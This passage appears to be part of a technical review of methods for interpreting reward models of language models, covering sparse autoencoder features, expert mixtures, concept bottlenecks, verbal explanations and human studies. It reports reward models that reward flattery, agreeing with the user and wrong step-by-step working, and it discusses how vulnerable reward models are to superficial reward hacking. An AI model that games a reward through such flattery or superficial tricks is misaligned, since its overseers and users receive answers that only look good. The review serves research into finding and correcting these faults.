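Each unit of feature i's activation changes the reward by a fixed amount, w·dᵢ, which a researcher can compute without running the model. The last term is the reward contributed by the autoencoder's reconstruction error, and no feature explains it. Features at an earlier layer have no such fixed effect on the reward, because the remaining layers are nonlinear.

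### Which features moved an existing preference model

Smith and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, applied sparse autoencoders to an existing seven-billion-parameter reward model trained on a public set of about 160,000 human comparisons of chatbot responses. They trained autoencoders with about 32,000 features each at six of the model's layers.

To find the features that mattered, they took the 2,000 comparisons with the largest gaps in reward. They used a quick approximation based on slopes to estimate how much the reward would change without each feature. They then removed the 300 most promising features one at a time, running the model again after each removal. Finally, they wrote short exchanges to check what they thought each feature meant.

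One feature responded to "I don't know". Removing it raised the reward of one response from 4.79 to 6.02. Other features lowered the reward for repeated text and for pieces of web addresses. The reward model scored a response with a made-up address below an irrelevant fact about Paris. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer raised its reward, as did telling the user "You're right" and admitting a mistake. The admission also raised the reward on three other factual questions.

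The tests are good evidence that these features affect the reward. For repeated text, Smith and Brinkmann tried five questions with several phrasings each. Removing the features had the largest effect on exact repeats, a small effect on paraphrases and none on ordinary answers. But the features rarely explained the whole difference in reward. Some difference remained after removing the five most important web-address features, and the padded answer usually still scored higher than the plain one after removing the "No problem" features. Features for famous names and films also seemed to affect the reward, but Smith and Brinkmann could not use them to change the reward of a new exchange.

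Smith and Brinkmann evaluated their autoencoders by comparing the original and reconstructed hidden states, but did not report how much reconstruction changed the rewards. Reconstruction was worst in the later layers, and they suggest that a reward model's later hidden states may not be sparse sums of features. They also suggest training future autoencoders to preserve differences in reward as well as the hidden state.

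One reader of the study asked whether anyone could have found the same faults by reading high-scoring responses and editing them, which is common practice in AI companies. Smith and Brinkmann replied that an edit often changes several things at once. For example, shortening a response may also remove its final full stop, and features can reveal such side effects. They did not compare the two approaches.

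Another reader counted phrases in the training data. When only one of the two responses contained a secure web address, people rejected that response in 940 pairs and preferred it in 199. For "I don't know" the counts were 230 and 165, so a flat penalty on the phrase would misrank about 42% of those pairs. Either the model made many such mistakes, or other features offset the penalty in ordinary text but the handwritten exchanges didn't activate them.

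Nadaf's results show why removing features is a better test than adding up their contributions to the reward. Nadaf split the rewards of two widely used models, Skywork and ArmoRM, into contributions from each part of each layer, then swapped each part's activity between the preferred and rejected responses and recorded how much the reward changed. Over about 695 pairs per model, the rankings of parts by contribution and by swapping effect had average correlations of −0.256 and −0.027, so a part's share of the sum did not predict its effect. These parts are not autoencoder features, but a feature's contribution comes from the same kind of sum and needs the same check.

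The gap in reward between two responses also formed late in the models. In Skywork, half of the final gap had appeared only after about 90% of the layers. In ArmoRM, the average depth at which this happened was between 64% and 78% of the layers, depending on the type of question. An autoencoder in the middle of such a model can have good features even though most of the gap forms in later layers.

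### SARM puts the features inside the reward

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoid the problem of later layers by discarding them. Their model, SARM, is simple by design in its final step, because a weighted sum reads the features directly:

r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_Mz_M

They first trained a TopK autoencoder at the middle layer of a Llama 3 language model, using 50 million sequences of general web text. They used the hidden state only at the last token of each sentence, hoping to get features that describe a whole passage rather than a single word. They then froze the encoder and trained the layers below it, together with the weights w, on about 80,000 comparisons.

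SARM is therefore a new reward model, and its features do not explain the full-depth models it competes with. For example, they cannot show why Skywork scores one answer above another, even though the two models have closely related training data.

The number of features is 16 times the size of the hidden state, and the number active at once is 3/64 of that size. With a hidden state of 4,096, this gives

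16 × 4,096 = 65,536 features

3/64 × 4,096 = 192 active features per response

Only 0.3% of the features are active, but the explanation of one score still has 192 entries, compared with 12 terms in the HalfCheetah formula and 17 leaves in the best tree for chasing a jet. Comparing two responses can involve up to 384 features. A person who spent one minute checking each label in the dictionary would need about 27 working weeks to check them all.

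Much shorter explanations may be possible. On a smaller model with a 3,072-dimensional hidden state, Zhang and colleagues reduced the active features from 144 to 48, and the benchmark score fell only from 62.5 to 62.0. They kept 144 to balance readability and reconstruction.

### SARM's scores, labels and edits

RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, checks whether they rate the better response higher in six categories. The version of SARM built from an eight-billion-parameter model scored higher overall than every model Zhang and colleagues compared it with.

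| Category | SARM-4B | Skywork-Llama-8B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 73.6 | 71.8 | 72.3 |
| Factuality | 68.5 | 69.7 | 82.9 |
| Precise instructions | 42.5 | 40.6 | 39.7 |
| Maths | 63.9 | 60.1 | 65.2 |
| Safety | 91.3 | 94.2 | 87.3 |
| Focus | 96.0 | 94.1 | 73.4 |
| Ties | 79.6 | 71.7 | 85.4 |

About 70% of SARM's lead over Skywork comes from the ties category, and SARM scores lower than Skywork on factuality and safety. Still, the result shows that a reward model can use a linear head on sparse features without losing accuracy on this benchmark.

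However, a high score doesn't show that the features are meaningful. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, the model scored 68.4, higher than two of the conventional eight-billion-parameter models in their comparison. With the pretrained features, it scored 5.2 points more.

GPT-4o wrote the labels after reading passages that activated each feature. Some labels fit their features' weights well, such as "harmful actions and advice" at −0.00088 and "calculations and programming" at +0.00080. Others are loose. One of the three printed examples for "ethical considerations" is a routine offer to answer more questions. The same sentence about reusable code illustrates both "calculations and programming" and "general advice", so it does little to distinguish them.

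Even an accurate label can mislead a reader about why a reward model prefers one answer to another. If two answers to a maths problem activate the calculation feature equally, the feature adds the same amount to both scores and does not affect which answer scores higher. The label does not indicate that the feature distinguishes correct calculations from incorrect ones.

A feature's meaning could also have shifted during reward training, because the layers below the frozen encoder kept changing. GPT-4o labelled the features after this training, so the labels describe their final meanings. But reward training did nothing to keep each feature to one topic, and SARM no longer uses the decoder, which could be used to measure how well the features represent the hidden state.

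To test whether people could edit the reward, Zhang and colleagues chose the feature most closely associated with safe responses and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores rose for the preferred responses to safety prompts and barely changed for all other responses, including the rejected responses to the same prompts.

This result follows partly from arithmetic, since changing one weight cannot change the score of a response in which that feature is inactive, but it also shows that the feature was active mostly on the intended responses. Zhang and colleagues plotted the change in scores but did not train a chatbot on the edited reward, so the test doesn't show whether optimisation would produce safer answers or merely more text that activates the feature.

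### SparseRM and random directions

In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) use a ready-made autoencoder and leave the language model unchanged. They pick the 128 features that are active more often in preferred responses than in rejected ones by the largest margin, and the 128 that most favor rejected responses. They then measure how far the model's hidden state extends along each feature's direction, and a small neural network turns the 256 measurements into a score.

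The result takes little compute to train but is harder to interpret than SARM. All 256 measurements are usually non-zero, and the network that combines them is nonlinear, so no feature has a fixed weight.

Liu and colleagues also tested other inputs to the small network. The table shows how often each version preferred the right response.

| Input | Safety | Red-teaming | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
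| Strengths from the autoencoder | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| The 256 chosen directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| The whole hidden state | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

The sparse strengths, the part a person could read most easily, did about as well as random directions. The chosen directions nearly matched the whole hidden state. When Liu and colleagues used each reward model to filter training data for a chatbot, the chosen directions did slightly better than the whole hidden state, with a safety score of 79.9% compared with 78.7%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the directions being more stable when the chatbot's own responses differ from the training data.

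### A few experts in place of thousands of features

Another way to make a reward model sparse is to divide the work between a small number of scorers. In a *mixture of experts*, a *router* reads the prompt x and decides how much each expert's score for the response y should count:

r(x, y) = π₁(x)r₁(x, y) + π₂(x)r₂(x, y) + … + π_K(x)r_K(x, y)

The weights π add up to 1. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* that ordinary training produces experts that are hard to tell apart. They added three penalties. The first pushes the router to rely on few experts for each prompt, the second pushes it to use all the experts over many prompts, and the third discourages correlation between the experts' outputs.

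Five experts were first trained on Reddit questions from four known categories: academic, professional, cooking and fiction. The model was not given the categories. An expert's *purity* is the share of the 50 prompts routed most strongly to it that belong to its main category.

| Model | Accuracy | Purity | Share of categories found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scorer | 70.7% | – | – |
| Ordinary mixture | 72.9% | 60.8% | 67% |
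| Sparse mixture | 70.2% | 84.8% | 100% |

For a question about crushing garlic, the sparse mixture gave its cooking expert a weight of 0.88, while the ordinary mixture weighted all its experts nearly equally. Sparsity lowered accuracy by 2.7 points, mainly on academic and professional questions, where the router often gave the most weight to an expert that was not the best one.

The clean division also depends on the strengths of the penalties. In single runs that used all the experts and kept the routing selective, purity ranged from 43% to 86% as these strengths varied.

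To test whether the experts did what their prompts suggested, Wang and colleagues trained ten experts on a dataset in which the better response depends on a stated quality, such as clarity or creativity. They then removed the statement and raised the weight of the expert most associated with that quality. Giving that expert all the weight corrected more than 60% of the choices that were wrong without it and made few correct choices wrong. Experts picked at random also changed many choices, so some of the effect came from differences among the experts, but choosing the matching expert improved the result further.

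On a broader dataset, the sparse mixture had 20 experts with labels such as "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem". A language model judged whether new prompts fitted each label, and Wang and colleagues correlated its answers with the routing weights. The average correlation was 0.38 for the sparse mixture and 0.29 for the ordinary one. On the same kind of test, SARM scored 0.09 and WIMHF, a method for describing preference data, scored 0.21. SARM was also less accurate than the sparse mixture (75.7% compared with 83.8%), although it had beaten conventional models on RewardBench 2. The sparse mixture started from a strong reward model, so the kind of feature may not explain the whole gap.

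Twenty labels are much easier to read than 65,536, but they overlap. Three experts specialise in requests for advice and three in harmful requests. The labels also describe the prompts an expert receives, not the responses it scores highly. Knowing that an expert handles cooking questions doesn't tell a reader whether it gives higher scores to short recipes or safe ones. Each expert is also a weighted sum over thousands of unnamed numbers.

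The same group tried to fix this in *Beyond Routing Weights* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026). They chose each expert's examples by its effect on a comparison between responses A and B:

contribution = π(x) × |r(x, A) − r(x, B)|

An expert with a weight of 0.9 that scores the two responses 0.1 apart contributes 0.09. One with a weight of 0.3 that scores them 2 apart contributes 0.6, so it better shows what decided the comparison. The training penalties also apply to these contributions. The table gives results on Reddit data. Fidelity is again the correlation between a label and the behaviour it describes. The last two columns use the examples most characteristic of each expert or feature.

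| Model and source of labels | Accuracy | Fidelity | Agrees with the full model | Removal changes the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARM, feature strengths | 62.7% | 0.16 | 68% | 1.4% |
| Sparse mixture, routing weights | 70.4% | 0.34 | 62% | 2.2% |
| Sparse mixture, contributions | 68.6% | 0.42 | 93% | 7.2% |

Five human annotators also rated the contribution-based examples as the most coherent. But removing an expert changed the model's choice in only 7.2% of the cases that best illustrated its role, and in 1.3% of cases in the broader dataset. An expert's label therefore usually describes a judgement that the model would make even without that expert.

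### Are autoencoder features real?

Labels for an autoencoder's features are useful only if the network computes with those features. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders find the true features in artificial data. They built 100-dimensional hidden states from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time and realistic differences in how often each was active. All four types of autoencoder they tested reconstructed about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, while TopK, the type SARM uses, recovered 43%.

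Almost all the directions they found were common. In a reward model, this would matter most for rare but severe penalties, like the one for the broken vase. An autoencoder could reconstruct hidden states well on average and still have no feature for that penalty, so the penalty's absence from a list of features is weak evidence that the reward model doesn't apply it.

One study compared ordinary autoencoders on real language models with versions that had some parts held at or near random values. Machine-written labels scored 0.90 for the ordinary features and 0.87 for the restricted ones. On a test of editing specific facts through the features, the scores were 0.72 and 0.73. A language model can therefore write a convincing label for a feature that training has hardly shaped, and a successful edit does not prove that the feature came from the network.

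Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether autoencoder features make it easier to detect known properties of a text, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. They used 113 datasets and chose the best method on validation data. Adding autoencoder features to the options slightly lowered the average result under normal conditions and gave no consistent benefit with few examples or unbalanced classes. In direct comparisons, logistic regression on the hidden state performed better than autoencoder features on mislabelled data and unfamiliar text. They list Smith and Brinkmann's study among the few positive results for autoencoders, but caution that such studies examine one case each and vary in how carefully they test alternatives.

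*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) replies that these tests start from a concept somebody has already named, so a simple detector trained on that concept should do well. It argues that autoencoders are more useful when nobody knows what to look for. The preference model is such a case, since few people would have thought to test whether it rewarded "Thank you. No problem!" This argument doesn't address the results of Korznikov and colleagues, whose autoencoders failed at discovery itself. But it does suggest a sensible use for the features, which is to identify possible faults that a researcher then confirms by editing responses and checking the original reward.

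Some recent work makes narrower use of sparse features in existing reward models. *SteerRM* (2026) creates pairs of responses that differ in formatting, finds the features that respond to the difference, and suppresses them whenever the model scores a response. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) looks for features that make a model change its preference when someone rewords a response without changing its meaning. Neither method needs a label for every feature or a complete account of the reward, and both leave the reward model's weights unchanged.

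### Naming the features first

*Concept bottleneck reward models* avoid the labelling problem by starting with the names. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, chose ten concepts: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. One network scores the response on each concept, another sets the weight of each concept from the prompt, and the reward is the weighted sum:

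r(x, y) = w₁(x)c₁(x, y) + … + w₁₀(x)c₁₀(x, y)

Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.6 and readability a weight of 0.1 for a maths question, and one answer is 1 point more correct but 2 points less readable than the other. If the other concepts are equal, the more correct answer scores higher by 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. A person can follow this calculation, which has at most ten terms, and can object to any of the weights.

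The concept network needs labeled examples of each named concept. Laguna and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge which of two responses was better on a given concept. To reduce the number of labels needed, the model estimates its uncertainty about each concept, and the method requests the labels expected to reduce that uncertainty most. Concept accuracy rose faster than with randomly chosen labels, while accuracy on overall preferences stayed about the same.

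They designed the method partly in response to ArmoRM, which combines 19 named objectives in a similar way. They criticise ArmoRM for repeating some concepts, using datasets labelled for different concepts, and never testing whether the concept scores were accurate.

A concept score is still the output of a network, so a reader can tell from its name only what the designers intended it to measure. The concepts are also broad. "Helpfulness" is close to a synonym for the preference the model is supposed to explain, so a reader learns little from a large weight on it. If people in the training data tended to reject responses with web addresses, a concept model could learn the same penalty as the model Smith and Brinkmann studied. The penalty would appear as a slightly lower score for helpfulness or readability, and a reader couldn't trace it to the address from the ten scores.

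## Short verbal explanations of language model preferences

Two methods from 2026 have language models write the descriptions after reading responses, instead of fixing the concepts in advance. Both produce a short list of descriptions such as "refuses user's request". WIMHF describes what people chose in a set of comparisons, while RewardExplainer describes what an existing reward model scores highly.

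### Thirty-two differences between responses

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduced WIMHF. The method starts from *embeddings*, lists of numbers (here 1,536) that a general-purpose model computes to represent the meaning of a text. WIMHF subtracts one response's embedding from the other's in each pair, then trains a sparse autoencoder on the differences. A feature is positive if response A has more of some quality, negative if response B does, and zero if the two don't differ in it.

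The dictionary has 32 features, compared with SARM's 65,536, and about four are active for any pair. Larger dictionaries mostly added near-duplicates and did not predict people's choices any better.

To label a feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which the feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the responses. A smaller model then uses the description to pick the better-fitting response in each of 300 other pairs. Movva and colleagues keep the label only if these picks correlate significantly with the feature's values. On average, 19.6 of the 32 labels passed. When the researchers skipped the autoencoder and labelled the 32 embedding numbers that varied most, 12.7 passed.

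The last step relates each feature to the human choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and σ turns the total into a probability, as in the soft decision trees. A positive β means people chose the response with more of the feature more often than the responses' lengths would predict.

Movva and colleagues applied the method separately to seven datasets: votes on the chatbot comparison site LMArena, upvotes on Reddit, and the collections Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, PKU-SafeRLHF and Tulu 3. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, so the sentences cover matters of taste and judgement. The table gives some of the results, with the change in win rate measured in percentage points between responses of equal length.

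| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |
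| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |

The same quality can help a response in one dataset and hurt it in another. Flippant jokes make a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena but less likely in HH-RLHF. Developers often mix such datasets to train one reward model, which then receives contradictory evidence.

A sentence with a weight still doesn't explain why people chose as they did. Community Alignment annotators tended to reject responses that brought up sustainability, probably because it was an irrelevant digression. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, the prompts had nothing to do with the topic. Hostility to environmental concerns is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could nevertheless learn the simpler rule and penalise sustainability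 even when a user asks about it.

The weight is also an average over people who disagree. Community Alignment annotators strongly favoured bulleted lists over paragraphs overall, but the researchers estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs.

### How much of people's choices the features predict

To find out how much the features leave out, Movva and colleagues used them to predict human choices and compared their accuracy with that of a reward model fine-tuned from the three-billion-parameter language model Llama-3.2-3B. They measured accuracy by *AUC*, the chance that a predictor gives a higher score to a random pair in which A won than to a random pair in which B won. Guessing gives 0.5. The last column shows the features' improvement over guessing as a share of the reward model's improvement.

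| Dataset | 32 sparse features | Full embeddings | Reward model | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

The 67% headline figure therefore covers a wide range of results. The features do best on LMArena partly because the reward model predicts those votes poorly. On HH-RLHF, they miss most of what the reward model has learned.

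About two thirds of the average shortfall is present in the full embeddings, before the autoencoder reduces them to 32 features. Embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct, and WIMHF embeds the responses without the prompt. In a separate test on HH-RLHF, adding terms for how the prompt and response interact raised the embeddings' AUC from 0.647 to 0.674. A better embedding might therefore help more than a longer list of sentences. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an earlier workshop paper on the method, reported that five to ten concepts account for much of what embeddings can predict.

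Movva and colleagues also compared the labels with notes that some Community Alignment annotators had written about why they chose a response. WIMHF never used these notes. For 60.4% of 5,000 notes, a language model judged that at least one of the pair's four active features matched the stated reason. For four random inactive features, the figure was 33.3%, so many labels are broad enough to match by accident. In another check, three machine learning researchers from outside the project rated 47 features that predicted choices. By majority, they found all 47 clear and 41 helpful for understanding what people prefer.

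In a competing method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), a language model proposes principles that might explain the choices, without using an autoencoder. The method then merges similar principles and keeps those that best allow a language model to reproduce the original choices. Movva and colleagues took the top ten features or principles from each method on five datasets. When the ten from each dataset were considered together, 43 of WIMHF's 50 features significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles tended to be more general, and none captured LMArena voters' preference for unsafe responses.

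### Flipping a thousand labels

LMArena voters' dislike of refusals was a safety problem. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one response correctly refused a toxic request, the other often complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. Movva and colleagues reversed the voters' choice in up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a new reward model on the relabeled data.

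The model trained on the original votes answered 8.9% of RewardBench 2's safety questions correctly, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Reversing 1,000 votes raised this to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on the other categories. The improvement shows that the feature identified examples that had shaped the reward model. The reversals also changed LMArena's own ranking of chatbots, with 16 of 30 models gaining or losing at least 50 rating points.

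### The same data can produce different reward models

In that experiment the reward model learned the preference that WIMHF had found in the data, but this doesn't always happen. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied four reward models trained on the same public dataset. They rewrote answers to make them longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, then had people and reward models choose between versions. On average, these qualities had a correlation of −0.12 with the human choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices.

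A reward model's preferences can differ considerably from those in its training data, as they do for technical jargon. In a sample of the training data, when only one of two responses contained jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time, which is barely a preference. Yet on the rewritten pairs, the reward models disagreed with the human majority about jargon more than half the time. A reader given an accurate description of the dataset would expect jargon to matter little, and so would not anticipate the models' behaviour.

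Two models can also learn different things from identical data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same comparisons, starting from different language models. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the model built on Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama favored variants of "Freedom". WIMHF would produce the same sentences for both because it does not use the reward model. Replacing the human choices in its last step with a reward model's choices would make the weights describe that model, at least on those pairs.

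### Explaining a reward model by rewriting responses

Changing a response and scoring it again shows more directly what a reward model rewards. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) starts from a pair of responses and a list of 15 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and harmlessness. For each attribute, GPT-4o makes the preferred response worse or the rejected one better. The explanation consists of the edits that reverse the reward model's preference and those that don't. In the paper's example, a student asks for exam advice. Making the preferred answer vague lowers its score but leaves it ahead, while making it encourage cheating puts it behind.

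The method works with any reward model whose scores are available, but it can't find a cause that isn't on the list. It also depends on edits that change only one thing. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed that this assumption can fail. They added typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only whether a review began with a vowel or a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the errors. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after the rewrite, which would suggest that the reward model dislikes opening vowels if the corrections were ignored.

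The researchers address this by rewriting twice. They had GPT-4o turn the corrected review back into one that began with a vowel, and this version also scored −5.6. The two rewrites have the same score because both lack the errors, so the estimated effect is 0. Over many reviews, the double rewrite kept the estimated effect near zero however many errors the researchers added. This method works if the accidental changes are similar in both directions and affect the score independently of the attribute being tested.

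### RewardExplainer

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, drop the fixed list and train a language model to propose causes. They call this model the *explainer*. It reads a prompt and two responses, is told which one the reward model scored higher, and writes short descriptions of behaviour that might account for the difference. Each description then faces two tests:

- adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response should raise its score
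- removing it from the higher-scoring response should lower its score

Training has two stages. The explainer first learns to imitate descriptions that GPT-4o wrote for 4,825 pairs. It then proposes several descriptions for each of 4,000 further pairs, another model carries out the edits, and the reward model scores the results. Further training makes the explainer more likely to write descriptions like those that passed both tests and less likely to write descriptions like the rest.

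In one published example, the reward model scored two wrong answers to the equation 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, where v is −1. It gave 4.8 to a worked solution ending in v = 24 and 2.4 to the bare answer v = 4. The explainer proposed that the model rewards step-by-step explanations. Adding steps to the bare answer raised its score by 1.3, and removing them from the worked solution lowered its score by 3.6. Users can learn from this that the reward model gives credit for working even when the working is wrong.

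He and colleagues tested each of three reward models on 300 new pairs, with three descriptions per pair. The ranges cover three explainers of different sizes. For the contrastive method, GPT-4o chose three of the 15 attributes for each pair.

| Reward model | Measure | Contrastive method | GPT-4o | Explainer after imitation | Explainer after full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | Passes both tests | 21% | 36% | 32–33% | 44–48% |
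| FsfairX | Identifies the preferred response | 74% | 75% | 73–76% | 89–92% |
| Skywork (1.7B) | Passes both tests | 23% | 35% | 25–28% | 38–41% |
| Skywork (1.7B) | Identifies the preferred response | 72% | 79% | 61–63% | 82–86% |
| RM-Mistral | Passes both tests | 19% | 38% | 36–40% | 43–45% |
| RM-Mistral | Identifies the preferred response | 74% | 77% | 75–80% | 87–88% |

Feedback from the reward model clearly helped. After imitation alone, the explainers did about as well as GPT-4o or worse, but after full training they beat it in every case. More than half of their descriptions still failed at least one test. The comparison with the contrastive method is also somewhat unfair, because that method was designed to show people the edited responses rather than to summarize its findings in an attribute name.

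It is hard to say what pass rate would be impressive. Any movement in the predicted direction counts as a pass, however small, so scores that moved up or down at random would pass both tests a quarter of the time. The contrastive method did worse than that, which suggests that an edit the rewriter could not make counted as a failure. Pass rates may also be biased upward, because an edit that merely made both a bad response and a good one more ordinary would pass both tests. He and colleagues used random edits as a control when they assessed rewriting quality, but not when they measured pass rates.

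### What the rewriting tests can miss

The edits still change other things, although two language models rated a sample of the rewrites above 9 out of 10 on average for changing only what they should. In one published example, the rewriter added an invitation to specify the type of wave by replacing an irrelevant question about water waves on the moon. The score rose by 2.5, and some of that may have come from deleting the irrelevant question. In another, it tried to make an answer about flying cattle more direct by adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to a muddled passage that suggested cattle might have wings, so the edit supplied a correct answer as well as a direct one. RewardExplainer compares each rewrite with the original response and doesn't use Reber and colleagues' second rewrite.

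In another example, the question was how many legs a MacBook has. The reward model scored "no legs" at 3.6 and "four legs" at −3.1, a gap of 6.7. Adding a description of the laptop's physical structure to the wrong answer raised its score by 5.7, and clarifying the context raised it by 5.6. Together, the two effects far exceed the gap, so they cannot be separate contributions to it. Perhaps both edits made it clear that laptops have no legs. Removing the same behaviours from the right answer lowered its score by only 0.7 and 0.3. All four changes count equally as successes. Jiang and colleagues' stricter test, whether the preference flips, would separate large effects from small ones, although it would also reject a real cause that is one of several.

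Training could make this problem worse. An explainer that learns from passed tests may come to favour behaviours, such as "provides a brief explanation", that are hard to add without improving the answer in other ways.

Tests that check behaviours one at a time are likely to reject those whose effects depend on each other, even when they explain the preference. Suppose a reward model gives 2 extra points to responses that have both numbered steps and a final summary, and the better response has both while the worse has neither. Adding just one of these to the worse response earns no extra points, so "uses numbered steps" and "ends with a summary" both fail. If either one is enough to earn the 2 points, adding one to the worse response raises its score, but both behaviours still fail because removing just one from the better response doesn't lower its score.

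The tests also cannot reveal a cause that the explainer never proposed. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model propose and refine possible biases over many rounds. They found that a leading Skywork model often mistakenly favours responses with redundant spacing. Few people comparing two answers would suggest spacing as the reason one scored higher. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that strong reward models favour the "styles" of particular language models. Such a style may combine too many small features to describe in a single sentence or remove with a small edit.

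### Naming the winner is easier than explaining it

The trained explainers score 82% to 92% for identifying the preferred response, much higher than their pass rates, but this is an easier test. A language model reads one description and the two responses, without seeing the responses' reward scores, and decides which response the description favours. Its answer is correct if the reward model gave that response the higher score.

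The explainer was given the winner before it wrote the description, so it can succeed by naming anything that the winner has and the loser lacks, even if that feature doesn't affect the reward model's score. If only the winning recipe mentions garlic, for example, "mentions garlic" identifies it perfectly. WIMHF's predictions are a harder test, because it fixes its features and weights before it is applied to the new pairs.

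Subtracting one rate from the other shows that, for every combination of explainer and reward model, at least 42% of the descriptions pointed to the right response but failed one or both of the rewriting tests. Some of these may describe real causes that the tests missed, for the reasons above. The others are true statements about the responses that don't explain the score.

A fairer forecast would use sentences written beforehand about the reward model as a whole. For RM-Mistral, He and colleagues produced such a list. They collected the descriptions from 100 pairs, merged similar ones and removed those specific to one task, which left 15 sentences. According to one, the model favours plain answers with little unnecessary commentary. According to others, it favours friendly conversational framing, broader background, and sometimes extra explanation that adds little information. Each may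 be right for some prompts, but the list doesn't give the conditions under which each applies. It also has no weights, whereas WIMHF's sentences come with numbers that a reader can add up. A reader therefore can't use the list to tell whether a two-line answer would beat a two-paragraph one.

The sentences are more useful as leads for finding faults. He and colleagues looked for descriptions that passed both tests on pairs where the reward model disagreed with people. For RM-Mistral, they found six suspected biases, including a preference for assertive wording, such as "you should expect around 70% accuracy" in place of "you can expect". They then inserted such behaviours into responses that people had rejected, and trained each reward model to keep scoring those responses lower.

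On RewardHackBench, which tests how vulnerable reward models are to superficial tricks, RM-Mistral improved from 70.2% to 78.7%, FsfairX from 70.2% to 77.8%, and Skywork from 76.9% to 78.0%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data gave 76.2%, 74.8% and 77.6%, so more than half of each gain came from extra training and the rest from targeting specific faults. These scores are for fixed test responses, so they don't measure how a chatbot trained on the corrected reward models would behave.

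## Whether people understand a simplified reward

Researchers who simplify a reward usually assume this makes it easier to understand, but few have tested this. Jenner and Gleave judged their plots by eye, and Bewley and colleagues read their own trees. The three researchers who rated WIMHF's labels did not have to use them to predict anything. Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah of MIT ran experiments in which other people read an explanation of a reward and then answered questions about it.

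### Lists of weights and examples of behaviour

An explanation of a reward can list its features and their weights, or show what an agent does when it follows the reward. Suppose a robot's reward is −1 for each step and −3 for each patch of mud it crosses. A viewer who doesn't know these weights could watch the robot take two extra steps to avoid one patch, then cross another where going around would take four extra steps. They could infer that the penalty for a patch of mud equals that of two to four steps. The examples are less exact than a list, but the viewer doesn't have to work out what the weights mean for behaviour.

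In 2021, Sanneman and Shah expected lists of weights to work best for simple rewards, and examples of behaviour to work better when rewards, features and environments were more complex. This is plausible because few people can consider 20 weights at once, while a video of a robot looks much the same however many terms its reward has.

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compared a broad range of explanations, using rewards with different numbers of features. Direct information about the reward worked well at every level of complexity, even though examples of behaviour had been expected to work better for complex rewards. The next most effective explanations were *abstractions*, which group related features. For example, "rough ground" might cover mud, sand and gravel.

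People understood rewards with more features less well and had a higher workload, which is direct evidence that feature sparsity helps readers. They also reported a higher workload when they received all or nearly all of the information about a reward. In the most complex settings, abstractions reduced the workload and people rated them more favourably.

Wehner and colleagues point out that the rewards in these experiments were linear. A list of weights describes a linear reward completely, which gives lists an advantage they might not have with nonlinear rewards. Knowing every coefficient helps much less with a formula like HalfCheetah's, where variables multiply one another.

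In the doctoral thesis *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) also varied how many tasks people had to do at once and how many agents shared the work. Across these experiments, complete information again had the drawback of increasing workload. Abstractions were a promising compromise, but the right ones depended on the task and the user.

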